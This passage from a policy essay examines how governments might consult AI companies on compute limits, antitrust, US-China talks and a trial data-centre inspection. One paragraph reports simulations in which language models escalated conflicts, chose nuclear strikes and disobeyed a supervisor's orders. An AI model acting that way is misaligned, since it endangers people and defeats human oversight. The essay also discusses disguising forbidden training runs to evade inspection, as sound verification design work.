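They give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. No instrument can measure whether an AI model would start a war. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour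 in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that disobeyed a supervisor's orders. These simulations are very different from real military command, but the results show why an inspector would want a test.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power for military systems only. They expect computing power to be a better indicator of danger in military AI than in civilian AI, and propose experiments to test this. But they also report that defence contractors are adopting commercial frontier models, so most of the training would happen in civilian data centres, outside the limit.

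They accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, but see a use meanwhile for confidence-building measures, in which states share information without agreeing to limits. Their case for involving researchers is convincing on measurement, since diplomats can't design a test for a model. It is weaker on leadership, because deciding how much risk a country should accept isn't a technical question, and many of the best researchers work for companies that a limit would restrict.

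### Are AI companies like chemical companies or drug companies?

The industries differ on most of the points that affected earlier consultations:

| | Chemical manufacturers, 1978–1992 | Drug companies, 1995–2001 | AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military revenue** | None from the weapons in question | None from the weapons in question | Contracts with armed forces, but small beside civilian sales |
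| **Concentration** | About 180 firms with over 90 percent of American capacity | Large firms with a strong trade association | A handful of American laboratories, with Chinese ones close behind |
| **Secrets** | Processes and catalysts | Microbes that a thief could grow | Finished models and training methods that a thief could copy |
| **Maturity** | Decades-old processes | A young, fast-growing industry | Large changes within months |
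| **Public pressure** | Strong after napalm and Agent Orange | Weak, because a ban already existed | Strong after the incidents of 2026 |

AI companies look most like the chemical manufacturers in the public pressure they face, some of which comes from their own staff. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that the scientist Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". But the chemical companies also had a treaty to influence, and no treaty on frontier AI is under negotiation.

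The small number of frontier AI companies should make consultation easier. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Consulting them would take a much smaller meeting than the 400-delegate conference that the chemical industry needed in Canberra. But the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models and models anyone can download are only about eight months behind, so models outside an agreement among American laboratories would soon have the same abilities as those it covered.

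AI is closer to biology on secrets, because someone who copies a model has the whole thing. AI also changes faster than either older industry did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 500 times longer in three years, the time between the Canberra conference and the finished chemical treaty.

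The comparison doesn't hold for what companies would give up, because a limit on frontier AI would affect their main product. A limit on military AI would affect only part of their business, and some campaigners want them to give up some military work even without a limit. Access Now, a digital rights group, says companies must refuse military contracts where they can't meaningfully prevent or mitigate serious abuses.

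The comparison with the chemical talks also fails because expertise is divided differently. In those talks, armies knew what nerve gas did and companies knew how factories worked, so neither could easily mislead the other. AI companies know the most about both the danger and the cost of controlling it, so governments would rely on them to judge the danger, which chemical companies never had to do.

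### Who would control the process?

That dependence makes capture by industry a serious worry. Amodei has called for both new rules and an exemption from competition law that would let laboratories coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies want both. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports both remarks.

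Companies cooperate readily when they all gain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum to stop Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This doesn't show whether they would share facts that might lead to limits on their own companies.

Governments can reduce the danger by asking companies what is feasible and what it costs, while deciding for themselves how much risk to accept. They could also consult people with different interests, including small firms and outside evaluators. Elon Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and they might learn trade secrets.

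Private meetings make regulatory capture harder to detect. If a threshold rises after a closed session, outsiders can't tell whether a company corrected a technical error or protected its next model. A government could publish each draft with its reasons for any change and keep only the company's data confidential. Publishing drafts would not solve the problem of military secrets, which caused more trouble than commercial ones in the chemical talks.

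Others may settle the rules before poorer states are invited. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that a process dominated by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. A dispute over access to technology also contributed to the failure of the biological weapons protocol. A trial at a large data centre could begin with only a few countries, but rules on cheap drones would need many countries to sign.

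Berke and colleagues want any restriction on access to dangerous capabilities to come with efforts to reduce the incentives to acquire them. States left out of company meetings can also discuss military AI at the United Nations. The General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

### Could companies legally agree to stop?

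American competition law may forbid the agreement companies say they need. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court might put a joint pause in that category.

An effective pause would need firm commitments, notice to the other companies, checks and penalties, but these would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead thinks safety might not be an adequate defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Even a company that expected to win might not want to spend years in court facing triple damages.

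Officials have been more relaxed about cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory that has a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on shared standards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

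Competition law is a much bigger obstacle to a private pact than to consultation. Companies can each give their figures to the government without showing them to one another, and the government can then set the limit. Felstead expects the problem largely to disappear if Congress requires companies to stop at set capability thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Other legal problems would remain, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders among them.

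### Would China take part?

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Yet later in 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons.

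Contacts between the US and China have grown since. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but left chip controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. By November they were moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Bessent then said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions four days before he spoke.

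Consultation with companies has been less inclusive. The Asilomar programme lists no speaker from a Chinese institution, and a Stanford scholar led the discussion of China. At a G7 summit lunch in June, Amodei proposed international cooperation that would exclude China, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). A coalition of allies might agree sooner, but it couldn't reassure American companies about Chinese competitors, the ones they cite most often. A broader meeting in Singapore in April 2025 brought together representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China (Euronews, 2025).

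The two countries could start with separate trials, as governments did for the chemical treaty when they practised inspections at their own plants. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms at companies that serve the public. But the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a Chinese laboratory. Each government could therefore run the same exercise at home and compare results before either had to admit the other's inspectors.

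### Talking while deployment continues

Meetings can also take up time without producing binding rules. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, the G7 lunch produced no binding commitments, and the group's work on AI since 2023 has led to principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* adds that the leaders' final texts didn't mention the reporting scheme that grew out of that work.

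The Canberra pledge wasn't binding either, but it proved useful because companies then worked alongside negotiators writing a treaty. A forum on frontier AI has no such negotiation to contribute to, so it needs to produce practical results itself, such as a working test or a draft rule.

The problem of delay is harder to answer. The nuclear powers carried out hundreds of tests while seismologists were perfecting ways to detect them. Governments could at least ask for temporary measures during the talks, as the biologists did in 1974. A full pause would be difficult to get, but companies could start by telling the government in confidence about their large training runs. Preparation might not take decades. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years, given serious effort.

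### From a first meeting to a trial inspection

Suppose the United States wants to prepare the rule described earlier, under which developers declare any training run above an agreed number of operations and open it to monitoring. The Institute for Progress has proposed a consortium of AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests AI. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, offer prizes for cheating undetected, and build a pilot data centre. One possible timetable, with illustrative dates, would be:

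1. At the first meeting, officials, laboratories, cloud companies and chip designers agree on the one fact that monitoring must establish, which is whether a run exceeded the threshold. A competition lawyer attends. Companies begin declaring large runs to the government in confidence.
2. By month three, each company has separately explained how it counts operations. The government publishes a draft definition and invites small firms, researchers and other countries to look for ways around it.
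3. By month six, two teams have small computing clusters and a mock agreement. Each can win a prize by breaking the agreement undetected or by proving that the other team broke it.
4. By month nine, engineers have fixed the weaknesses and repeated the contest with new teams.
5. By month twelve, one company hosts a trial inspection at a working data centre.

The contest would expose problems that might not come up in a meeting. Suppose a team disguises a forbidden run as 500 ordinary jobs, and inspectors repeat one job in every hundred, chosen at random, to check that it matches its description. If repeating a disguised job always exposes it, the chance of missing all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. If the team needs only 50 larger jobs, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. The inspectors should therefore sample by computation rather than by number of jobs.

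For the trial inspection, the company declares a month's training runs. With the company's consent, an independent organiser adds one large run that isn't on the list. Inspectors from the government and an allied country see power readings and job records but not the code, and rerun a sample of jobs. The company may use managed access but has to record what it withheld and why. Afterwards, a separate team tries to use everything the inspectors took away to work out things the inspectors didn't need to know, such as how many chips the company owns or when it will release its next model. China could run the same exercise at home, and the two governments could compare results through their new dialogue.

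The trial will have worked if the inspectors find the hidden run without raising many false alarms, and if the second team learns little. Later signs of success would be that the government changes its draft because of what the trial revealed, and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Another would be that a second company offers to host an inspection, preferably one that had expected to dislike it. Companies would also accept a threshold that covers the models they plan to train next. If the threshold ends up just above everybody's plans, the consultation has protected the companies. If the conference in April 2027 produces more principles but nobody is willing to host a trial, the Asilomar process will have stalled.
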